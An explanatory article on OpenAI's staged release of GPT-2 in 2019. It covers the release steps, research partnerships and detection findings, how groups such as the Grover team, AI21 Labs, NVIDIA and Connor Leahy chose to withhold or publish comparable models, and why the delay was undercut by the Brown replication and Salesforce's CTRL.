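# Staged release after GPT-2: which AI developers adopted it, and why

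## What did OpenAI do with GPT-2, and what is a staged release?

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. The lab thought people might misuse the full version, so it first published a much smaller one. Over the next nine months it published two larger versions and then, on 5 November, the full model. In May it began calling this procedure a "staged release", and it hoped developers of more powerful models would find the example useful.

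### Language models and the habit of sharing them

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. To write with one, a computer picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. During training, the model predicts the next word of a real text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its predictions improve. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced it.

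A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They set how strongly the units of a neural network connect with one another. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and the code that defines the network can run the model without its maker's knowledge. They can also train it further on texts they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

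GPT-2 wrote remarkably well by the standards of early 2019. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists discovering a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and a valley with a natural fountain. But it also made errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and OpenAI estimated that only about half of its samples were reasonable, even on subjects that come up often on the web.

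Researchers would ordinarily have expected OpenAI to put all of this online. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, traces this expectation to how the field publishes. Researchers make their names with short conference papers, which typically report an experiment measuring the effect of a change to a model. Other people need the code to repeat the experiment, and reviewers favor papers that link to it. For a large model, the code alone may not be much help, because retraining can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so authors are expected to upload the weights too. Not everybody complied in full, and Google and Facebook kept some datasets to themselves. Authors who did comply gave up control over how others used their work and could demand only a citation. Shevlane notes that risks to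 society had no particular role in this arrangement.

### The February decision and its reasons

In February OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the code for generating text with it, and a paper. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abuse and fake posts on social media, and produce spam and phishing. People could already do all of these things, but OpenAI's concern was that a model that writes passable text on demand makes them cheap to do in bulk.

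OpenAI described its decision as an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish the result, but it expected its approach to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Shevlane's interviews add motives that the post mentions only in part. A senior member of OpenAI recalled that some colleagues did not want the model out before the US midterm elections of November 2018. The same person called withholding it "a symbolic thing" as well, because researchers who did not start changing their publishing habits while the models were fairly harmless would not be ready when it mattered. In January 2019, a team at Google published a post about a related design and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications.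 People at OpenAI concluded that others were about to start the discussion, and they wanted to frame it first. OpenAI's staff admitted that the decision was partly about GPT-2 and partly practice for more dangerous models. Some outside researchers thought it was a publicity stunt.

In its February post, OpenAI said it was "not releasing the trained model" and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The post included no plan for further steps. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in an update in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the update as a revision of OpenAI's stance, while Shevlane treats it as a clarification. The February text fits a revision better, though staff may well have had later steps in mind. For about three months, outsiders could see only that OpenAI had published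 a small model and withheld the large ones.

### How the steps worked

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in early texts | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The two sets of figures refer to the same models, because OpenAI had miscounted and later corrected the numbers. The November date comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), a news report published the same day.

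OpenAI planned to watch how people used each version and use what it learned to decide about the next, more dangerous one. According to its May update, OpenAI considered several factors in releasing the 355-million-parameter version, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish an equivalent, how much demand there was for good uses, and what misuse it had seen or could infer. It judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and believed that many groups could already train something similar.

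Watching a small model does not reveal everything about a large one, so OpenAI also let selected outsiders study the versions it was still holding back. By August four research organisations were analysing both the 774-million model and the full one, as OpenAI reported that month:

- Cornell University studied how easily generated disinformation takes people in.
- The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists could use the model.
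- The University of Oregon built tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise the model's text after fine-tuning.

OpenAI drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models between organisations, and published it so that other developers could reuse it. Researchers without such an agreement got a dataset of roughly 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting, covering all four model sizes. This let them work on detecting GPT-2's output without the weights.

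The last step, releasing the full model, remained conditional, at least on paper. In August OpenAI planned to take it in "a few months," but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It did not say how much misuse would stop the release.

### What OpenAI found before the last step

OpenAI's fullest account of the release is a technical report with Irene Solaiman as lead author, which it published in August and revised in November. In it, OpenAI judged its own procedure favourably. MIT Technology Review summarised the report as concluding that both the staging and the partnerships were worth repeating. The report's findings are more mixed than that conclusion.

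In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that results of this kind made it more cautious about releasing models. By November, Cornell had compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

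A problem with that argument is that the larger jump, 0.65 points, lies between the medium model and the one released in August, and by November nobody could undo the August release. When a developer compares each version only with the one before it, each increase can look small even as the total grows. Still, OpenAI had to judge in November how much *extra* harm the full model could do, and comparing it with the August model does answer that question.

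Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and used it to generate propaganda for each. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not that anyone was doing it.

Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had suggested that a practical system would need 99.9% or better. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them generated by a model, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 generated posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so people would have written most of the flagged posts. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag only 990 human posts. OpenAI released the detector anyway, while acknowledging that adversaries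 could use it to practise evasion.

Finally, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was limited evidence of safety, because a developer cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. The delay also offered less protection by November than it had in February, because other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI still kept to its release sequence to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

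### Staged release and its neighbours

OpenAI's own definition, from May 2019, is short: "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to leave people time, after each stage, to assess the models and the effects of releasing them. Four years later Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, placed the practice on a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

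1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
2. Gradual or staged release, with GPT-2 as the model case.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through a website or similar interface, as with ChatGPT.
4. Cloud or API access: other people's programs can send requests to the model on the developer's servers. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in this way.
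5. Downloadable: the weights are available, though the training data or other parts may not be.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including the data.

The second level, staged release, is a route from one level to another, whereas the other five describe what people can do with a system at a given moment. Nobody can therefore recognise a staged release on its first day without knowing what the developer intends to do next. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 is difficult to place, since it was staged when OpenAI announced it and is downloadable now.

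Solaiman refers to a "predetermined amount of time", which is stricter than what OpenAI did, since OpenAI published no timetable for GPT-2 at the start and only a rough one in August. Under a slightly looser, workable definition, the developer makes a model available in planned steps, by model size or by group of users, and leaves time between the steps to study the risks. A developer that does this follows GPT-2 in the strict sense. The wide sense is restricted release, which is any release that gives some people less than full access, whether or not more access will follow.

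Withholding means announcing a model without giving outsiders the weights or any use of it. It is therefore a restricted release, not a staged one, unless the developer also plans steps towards opening the model. The same is true of gated weights, which a developer sends only to applicants it approves. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access, and considers it unreliable for weights because an approved researcher can pass the file on. GPT-2's partners had something close to gated weights, but as one step in a sequence that ended with publication.

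Hosted access (which from here on includes access through an API) differs from GPT-2's release in a more basic way. The developer keeps the model file, so it can monitor users, limit what they do or cut them off. OpenAI could do none of this once it had published the 774-million-parameter model, which is why the pauses between steps mattered so much. A company that offers a model only on its own servers indefinitely, with no plan to widen access, is restricting the model but not doing a staged release.

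The hardest case to classify is the selected-user preview, an initial period when only chosen organisations may use a new model. It counts as a staged release in the strict sense if the developer plans to admit more users later and studies the risks in the meantime. If the developer runs the preview to find bugs or please large customers, it counts only in the wide sense. Even when a preview meets the strict definition, the developer usually ends by opening a service to the public and keeping the weights, whereas OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights.

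Usage has drifted in this direction. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a staged approach that starts with research papers, then an API, and ends with the weights. These stages open up a single system by degrees, whereas OpenAI released four models of increasing size. Both approaches fit the strict definition. Solaiman's scale is also still discussed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes it mainly for leaving the choice of level to the developer, and proposes that regulators administer access instead.

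Even at the open end of the scale, many people may be unable to use a released model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what a developer makes available and who can actually use it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published. Running the model locally takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not including the servers.

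## Which groups followed OpenAI in 2019, and why?

In 2019, after OpenAI held back the large versions of GPT-2, five research teams and one student held back their own language models. Several of them thought such models were fairly harmless but waited anyway because they respected OpenAI's staff, felt they owed OpenAI something, wanted to avoid a quarrel, or hoped to set a precedent. In two of the six cases, the only explanations come from outsiders.

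OpenAI itself published the first list of followers in August 2019, writing that Hugging Face and the makers of the Grover model had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". In the same post, it argued that coordination between labs is difficult but possible, which gave it a reason to count generously. Its wording was weaker by November, when *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) credited other labs with a "similarly cautious mindset". OpenAI also said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them and said such conversations are awkward because they touch on proprietary systems. Nobody can give a full count, because outsiders cannot distinguish a group that keeps a model to itself for business reasons from one that is following OpenAI.

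Most of what is known about motives comes from Shevlane, who held 42 interviews, most about an hour long, with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane met some of them at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to researchers who had written conference papers. Most recipients never answered. Shevlane admits that those who did probably cared more than their colleagues about risk and publishing, and a few researchers declined because they did not think about such questions. The interviews can therefore show which reasons people had, but not how common each reason was. Most interviewees appear under pseudonyms. Shevlane also discloses starting a job at DeepMind, the AI lab owned by Google's parent company, in April 2022, after the first full draft.

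### Grover

The group that followed OpenAI most closely also disagreed with it. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, began work on Grover in April 2019 and published it in late May. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover as a model with the same architecture as GPT-2, trained only on 120 gigabytes of news articles with their headlines, authors, dates and web domains. A user can give Grover a headline and the name of a news site and get a matching article, whereas GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives. The team trained models with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the same sizes as the smallest, second-smallest and largest GPT-2 models, and called the largest Grover-Mega.

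Grover-Mega was probably better than GPT-2 at writing fake news. The team had it rewrite articles from propaganda websites and asked paid online workers how trustworthy each version seemed. The originals averaged 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's versions averaged 2.42. The workers mainly judged whether the style was like that of a trustworthy source, so the result does not show that readers would have believed the claims. Zellers, the lead author, also told Shevlane that Grover needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a realistic article.

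The team published the smaller generators, detectors of every size, and the training code (OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's). Anyone who wanted the weights of Grover-Mega had to apply. More than 30 research teams got them this way, according to *Why We Released Grover*, a 2019 essay in the online magazine The Gradient by Zellers, then a doctoral student. The vetting was light. Zellers told Shevlane that he looked applicants up on Google and that a university email address helped. On 17 September 2019 the team let anyone download the model without applying, saying that several other large language models were public by then. The restriction had lasted less than four months and ended seven weeks before OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

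In the essay, Zellers wrote that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired the decision to share Grover-Mega with researchers. But his reasoning was the opposite of OpenAI's. He thought existing models could not yet do much damage, because detectors recognise article-length machine-written text fairly easily and because keeping propaganda on message still takes a lot of human labour. He also thought that withholding a model would not stop a serious adversary, because the largest Grover had cost only about $35,000 ($25,000 for two weeks of computing and $10,000 for collecting the articles) and a well-funded attacker could pay for something bigger. Defenders need a strong generator to study attacks, and the same weights also make a good detector after some further training. If all of this is right, withholding the weights seriously hinders defenders while doing very little to stop attackers.

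Zellers and colleagues tested only the claim about detectors. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover-Mega and 5,000 by people. The detector built from Grover-Mega itself then classified about 92% of new articles correctly, compared with about 70% for the best detector built from another model. More than half of that lead came from Grover-Mega's size. It has 1.5 billion parameters, while the other models had at most 355 million. Among detectors with 355 million parameters, Grover scored about 80% and GPT-2 about 70%. The team could not test a detector built on the full GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it.

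Detection also got harder when the attacker had the bigger model. When the detector had 124 million parameters and the generator had 1.5 billion, even Grover's accuracy fell to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. This is consistent with Zellers's warning that the real danger lay in models larger than his, but fits less well with his confidence that publishing generators keeps defenders ahead. An adversary who secretly trained a larger model would have the advantage whether or not Grover-Mega was public.

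Despite the limited danger, Grover-Mega was held back because publishing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way", Zellers told Shevlane. He had spoken with other researchers who thought these models were dangerous, and he wanted to stay somewhere in the middle. Shevlane's impression was that Zellers would have been happy to publish everything at once, since he considered the detectors a sufficient defence. The application form was therefore a concession to colleagues' worries, and it gave up fairly little because the researchers Zellers most wanted to reach could still get the weights.

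OpenAI's restrictions helped bring about Grover. Before building it, a team at the University of Washington asked for access to GPT-2 through OpenAI's partnership programme. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered them a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change the sampling method, the rule for picking each next word from the likely ones. The team wanted to try sampling methods that are harder to detect, so it decided it could not do its research on those terms and trained its own model.

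Solaiman and colleagues mention that the Grover team discussed its findings with OpenAI, while Shevlane found that the team did not contact OpenAI before the first release. Both can be true if the discussion came afterwards. In that case, the team's caution came from its own reading of OpenAI's public example rather than from a private agreement.

Zellers was not satisfied with his own arrangement either. Checking every applicant took time, and he complained in The Gradient that his team had made up its rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group with a bigger model might choose different rules. He suggested that reviewers might study the code of a small version and then vote on whether the authors should publish the large one.

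### Hugging Face and AI21 Labs

In 2019 Hugging Face was still making a conversational AI product. It trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's announcement in February. On 9 May it published a blog post about the ethics of releasing its chatbot technology and said it was "not releasing a bigger model until they do", meaning OpenAI. The promise included no safety test, so Hugging Face could publish as soon as OpenAI did, whatever anyone had learned in the meantime. By 5 November the promise no longer restricted it.

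Someone at Hugging Face gave Shevlane two reasons for the company's promise to wait. It had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing a large version first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and it assumed that OpenAI would publish soon anyway. Neither reason concerns fake news. The second also makes the promise look like less of a sacrifice than it did in public, because a company gives up little by promising to wait if it expects to wait only a few months. Shevlane thinks Hugging Face probably also wanted to avoid the controversy of publishing before OpenAI, but the interviewee did not say so.

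AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, left the clearest record. By August 2019 it had built HAIM, a text generator designed to give writers more control over the result. OpenAI reported that AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version, which AI21 described as equal in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. In its announcement, which Shevlane reproduces, AI21 praised OpenAI's caution but said that people overemphasised the risk of fake news relative to the benefits of easier and better writing. It also doubted that anyone could suppress text generators, or that suppressing them would have much effect on fake news. AI21 still held back the larger model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem, writing that "we are following their lead regarding release policy for now."

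This is better evidence than most of what exists about the other followers. AI21 published its reason at the time, under its own name, and included the part that was unflattering to OpenAI. A company that only wanted to look responsible would hardly have added that it thought the worry exaggerated. (Respect for colleagues is of course also a pleasant thing to announce, and AI21 may have had commercial reasons that it did not mention.)

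AI21's remark about size shows that, by the summer, it was treating the largest models OpenAI and the Grover team had made public as a kind of ceiling. A limit on parameters is easy to follow because any developer can count them, but parameter count is a poor measure of danger. Shevlane points out that Grover was better at generating fake news than GPT-2, so a Grover model and a GPT-2 model of the same size did not carry the same risk. If the point was to delay convincing fake news, the Grover team should perhaps have stopped at a smaller size than OpenAI did.

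### NVIDIA, Facebook and Harvard

NVIDIA, the leading maker of the processors that train AI models, announced a larger model in August 2019. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest. Because models of this size strain the memory of a single processor, NVIDIA's engineers split the calculations inside each layer across several processors, which exchange results at a few fixed points. They used 512 processors in all. The model beat the previous best results on two standard tests of language prediction. NVIDIA published the code but not the weights.

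CAMERON, Shevlane's pseudonym for a senior member of OpenAI, said NVIDIA did this to avoid bad press after the fuss over GPT-2. CAMERON knew people at other labs, so this may be more than a guess. But CAMERON did not work at NVIDIA, and had an interest in this explanation because it would support another claim from the same interview. CAMERON claimed that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking loudly and at length about the harm AI could do, so that companies could no longer present a new model as purely good news.

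ROBIN, another of Shevlane's interviewees from OpenAI, gave a simpler explanation. NVIDIA sells processors and benefits when other people train large models on them. Code that makes this training easier helps sales directly, while a finished model that anyone can download helps much less. NVIDIA's head of research has described part of its research arm as developing software that needs NVIDIA's processors in order to drive demand for them.

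The hardware explanation accounts for more of what NVIDIA did, because it explains both why the company released the code and why it withheld the weights, whereas fear of bad press explains only the weights. Fear of misuse fits the overall decision badly, because the code made it easier for others to train models like the one NVIDIA was withholding. One student who had worked on copying GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high-school student could do it with Megatron's code and enough money. The hardware motive and fear of bad press may have worked together, since a company with little to gain from publishing weights would need only a slight worry about news coverage to withhold them. Still, NVIDIA is a weak example of a follower, because it might have released exactly the same things if OpenAI had never withheld anything.

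The joint team from Facebook and Harvard is an even less certain case. In *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) tested whether a detector trained on the output of some text generators would also work on others. For one of the harder tests, they trained a generator with 1.4 billion parameters on news articles and compared its design to that of the largest GPT-2, then unreleased. Their detectors were right only about 65% of the time on its text. The team did not publish this model. Shevlane treats it as an early case of a large company withholding models because of risk, but could not get an interview with the researchers. They may have worried about misuse, or they may have seen the generator as test equipment that nobody else needed. Even before GPT-2, researchers did not always publish every model they trained.

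Bakhtin and colleagues' experiment bears on Zellers's argument that defenders need the weights, because it also used the samples of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI had published in place of the larger models. After training on samples from the full GPT-2, their detector distinguished new ones from human text with 95% accuracy for one sampling method and 99% for the other. Defenders could therefore build a strong detector without the model's weights. But when the detector had seen no text from GPT-2, its accuracy fell to 79% and 61% respectively. OpenAI's samples also covered only the sampling methods that OpenAI had chosen, and an attacker could use others. Zellers was right that some research on defences needed more than samples, but he had less reason to say that withholding the weights left defenders helpless.

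### Connor Leahy's change of mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody talked him out of it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using free computing from Google. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need", and he thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with enough computing power.

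Leahy had admired OpenAI, but he saw its decision to withhold GPT-2 as corporate greed, a large organisation hoarding information. He also thought of himself as a hacker, someone attracted to what is off limits. OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and frightening, which he believed discouraged established researchers from replicating it and made the work more exciting for him. The publicity around withholding the model helped to produce a replication.

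Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Without scolding him, Clark explained how people might misuse the model in more detail than OpenAI's blog post had, and brought up the Russian disinformation campaign on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy liked the people at OpenAI and took the risk more seriously after the call, but he still meant to publish his model.

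Leahy then spoke with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make AI systems safe when they are far more intelligent than people. Shlegeris did not expect publishing the model to do much direct harm. He thought a program that made babble easier to produce was a small danger compared with the systems that might come later. He cared about whether the developers of those systems would feel able to take their time. A lab has less reason to pause over safety if it knows that somebody else will publish immediately. He saw GPT-2's staged release as an early attempt to build a better habit, which Leahy was about to undermine.

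Leahy changed his mind at once. Clark's argument depended on Leahy's copy of GPT-2 adding noticeably to the world's disinformation, which Leahy had good reason to doubt, since he thought so many other people could make one. Shlegeris granted that doubt from the start. He argued that releasing the model would do harm by showing that nobody has to respect a request for caution, largely regardless of whether the model was dangerous or another student would publish one the next month. Leahy thought there was a small chance that people would later treat GPT-2 as a case study in how AI researchers set norms, and he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break one.

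The argument's weakness is that it works just as well for a lab that is wrong about the danger, or that is using safety as an excuse to protect its lead. A rule of always deferring to whoever asks for caution would let any developer stop its competitors from publishing. Leahy's version was milder. He wanted researchers to be able to say they were unsure about a model and needed more time without being mocked. Others could still disagree with them, and even publish in the end.

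It may also have helped Shlegeris that he spoke second, after Clark had already softened Leahy's view of OpenAI, and that Leahy greatly admired MIRI's work. Leahy now had less to lose from giving way, too, because his model had turned out to be bad. In a short *Addendum* to his decision, he compared its perplexity with GPT-2's on three standard sets of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

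| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had made mistakes in measuring the model's quality and had published his announcement in a hurry. With OpenAI's help, he concluded that his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February, so withholding it would do little to protect the public. He said he was withholding it anyway because a more skilled person might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would undercut what he had just written about trust between researchers.

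It is hard to know what Leahy would have done with a model as good as OpenAI's. Publishing it would have brought him more fame, so withholding it would have been a larger sacrifice. But the argument that persuaded him would also have been stronger, because publishing a working copy on 1 July would have ended OpenAI's experiment four months early. Leahy said the model's quality made no difference to his main argument.

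### The reasons, sorted

| Who held back | Reason for holding back | Who reported the reason | Agreed with OpenAI about the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover team | Colleagues would object | Its lead author | No, thought the danger limited for now |
| Hugging Face | Fairness to OpenAI | An interviewee at the company | Not clear |
| AI21 Labs | Respect for colleagues | The company, at the time | No, thought the risk overemphasised |
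| NVIDIA | Bad press, or little to gain from publishing weights | Two interviewees at OpenAI | Not known |
| Facebook and Harvard | Possibly misuse | Shevlane, without an interview | Not known |
| Connor Leahy | Precedent | Leahy | Only in part |

OpenAI gave fear of misuse as the reason for its own decision, but this motive is the hardest to find among the groups that followed it. Zellers and colleagues called the threat from fake-news generators "real and dangerous", but used this to argue for giving researchers the weights. Leahy took misuse more seriously after talking to Clark, but not enough to change his plans. Misuse may have been the main reason only for Facebook and Harvard, where the evidence is weakest.

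Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI out of fairness and respect. Those reasons no longer applied once OpenAI had published its full model, because there was nobody left to be fair to and no lead to follow. Neither company committed itself to holding back its next model. Fear of disapproval is a more durable reason, because people can disapprove of any model they consider dangerous. Zellers worried about other researchers and CAMERON discussed journalists, but withholding a model may please journalists and annoy researchers who want to check the work.

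Leahy's reason was the only one that concerned models beyond GPT-2, and the closest to OpenAI's private view of GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models. OpenAI's February post said that the field would eventually need to deal with publication norms, but it emphasized misuse. That may have been a mistake, because researchers could decide that GPT-2's output was not very frightening and conclude that OpenAI no longer had a case, as Leahy nearly did. OpenAI might have persuaded more of them by admitting from the start that practicing for later models mattered as much as GPT-2 itself, although people who already suspected a publicity stunt would probably have taken this as proof.

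The groups that followed OpenAI also copied its limit on release more readily than its practice of studying the risks between steps. Hugging Face and AI21 tied themselves to OpenAI's decisions and announced no studies that would decide when they published. NVIDIA and the Facebook-Harvard team announced no further steps. Only Grover comes close to staged release in the strict sense. Its team released small models to everyone and the largest to researchers, then released the largest to everyone. The team took that last step because other groups had published large models, and it cited no findings from the 30 research teams.

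## Who published comparable models anyway, and did the delay still work?

Three groups published models at least as large as the full GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a copy in August 2019. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger, and the Grover team made its largest model available to everyone after initially withholding it. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but a comparable model was public after about six. Critics thought even six months was too long, because the delay held up work on defences.

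### Why one publisher is enough

A staged release can delay access to a kind of model only if everyone else who can build one also waits. If even one group lets anyone download its model, persuading the others to wait achieves little. Suppose ten groups could build one and each independently has a 90% chance of waiting. The chance that all ten wait is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With fifty groups, it is about 0.5%.

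Research groups influence each other's decisions to publish. OpenAI was counting on this when it delayed the full GPT-2, but once one group has published, the others have less reason to hold back. The Grover team gave this as its reason for releasing its largest model, and a senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2.

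AI research was spread across many groups. Shevlane counts over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations at ICML 2020, one of the field's main conferences, and 54% of the papers had only university authors. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Companies can review a paper first and block it, so Shevlane thinks they were better placed to take part in a delay. That seems right, but a company with this power may still choose to publish, as Salesforce did.

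The field also moves in small steps. One DeepMind researcher complained to Shevlane that the first- and last-listed authors get most of the credit for a paper, which discourages people from joining big projects. Instead, they write many short papers, each improving a little on the last. So by the time a striking model appears, most of the methods needed to copy it are already in print. It is also hard to say which step was dangerous. A critic of OpenAI joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best result on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". Other researchers saw the warning as a bid for scientific credit, since calling a model uniquely risky implies that it is uniquely good.

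Finally, researchers build careers on publishing, and a public warning makes a topic more attractive. The question of how dangerous GPT-2 was made a good subject for a paper. OpenAI also could not easily tell who was working on such a paper, because labs usually keep their results private until they publish. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had progressed.

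### The Brown replication

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019) publicly released the weights of a model that size, with 1.5 billion parameters, and announced it in a blog post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*.

OpenAI had withheld its training text, so the students had to rebuild it. They knew that OpenAI had used web pages recommended on Reddit, so they collected links with more than three upvotes, extracted the text, kept what was in English and removed near-duplicates. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests use it, and any document shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team behind Grover, which had followed OpenAI most closely, supplied the training code that helped the students undo the delay. The students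 changed what the code trained the model to do and left most of the settings alone.

According to Shevlane, the copy generally scored a little worse than the full GPT-2 at predicting text and better than the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released that same week.

Gokaslan and Cohen had first wanted to study GPT-2, but did not get access from OpenAI. They also wanted a public version against which researchers could compare later models. In their post, they argued that OpenAI's strategy assumed GPT-2 was hard to copy, yet "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" had copied it, so many others could too. They reasoned that publishing the weights would therefore help attackers little, while giving defenders a tool for recognising generated text. In *AI's Robin Hood*, a profile for Brown's alumni magazine, Brook (2025) describes the motive more simply,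 saying that Gokaslan disagreed with OpenAI and wanted to prove a point.

The students wrote to the GPT-2 researchers several times with technical questions and got no answer. They never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team. Unlike Leahy, they announced a finished release, so nobody had a chance to talk them out of it. A conversation might not have changed much, because the argument that persuaded Leahy was about precedent, and the students thought the precedent was bad.

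Their training text, published as OpenWebText, has stayed in use longer than their model. In 2023 people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Releasing the text arguably undermined OpenAI's plan more than releasing the model did, because after August 2019 anyone who wanted to train a model like GPT-2 could skip collecting the data.

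### CTRL

Salesforce built *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) as a text generator that people could steer, not as a copy of GPT-2. An ordinary language model estimates the probability of the next word given those before it, p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). CTRL adds a control code c, so its estimate is p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c). In training, each passage began with a code for its origin, such as Wikipedia, horror stories, product reviews or a web address. A user who enters one of these codes gets text of that kind.

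CTRL generated a positive review of a hair product when given the code for reviews and a rating of 5.0, and a complaint about a flimsy phone case when the rating was 1.0. The researchers also made up web addresses for CNN articles about an American president meeting a British prime minister. CTRL generated text about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018.

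Some researchers had dismissed the worries about GPT-2, arguing that nobody could control what it wrote. CTRL considerably weakened that argument because users could steer its output. It may well have been more useful for producing fake reviews and fake news than the model OpenAI was withholding, and with 1.63 billion parameters it was the largest language model anyone had released.

Before releasing CTRL, Keskar and colleagues imagined how people might abuse it, without trying to estimate how likely each abuse was. They had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, review their plans. With the weights they published a code of conduct asking people not to use the model to promote violence, hate, environmental destruction or human rights abuses, and conceded that the code had "no legal force". They also asked users to email them about what they were doing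 with the model.

Salesforce could have learned about surprising and honest uses through the email address, but hardly about propaganda, because a propagandist has no reason to write in. The outside review was a more serious step and went further than anything the Brown students did, but the Partnership on AI could only advise. Its research director, Peter Eckersley, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's staged release was "a useful experiment". Within weeks, Salesforce had consulted the same organisation and published everything at once. Salesforce did not contact OpenAI's policy team before the release.

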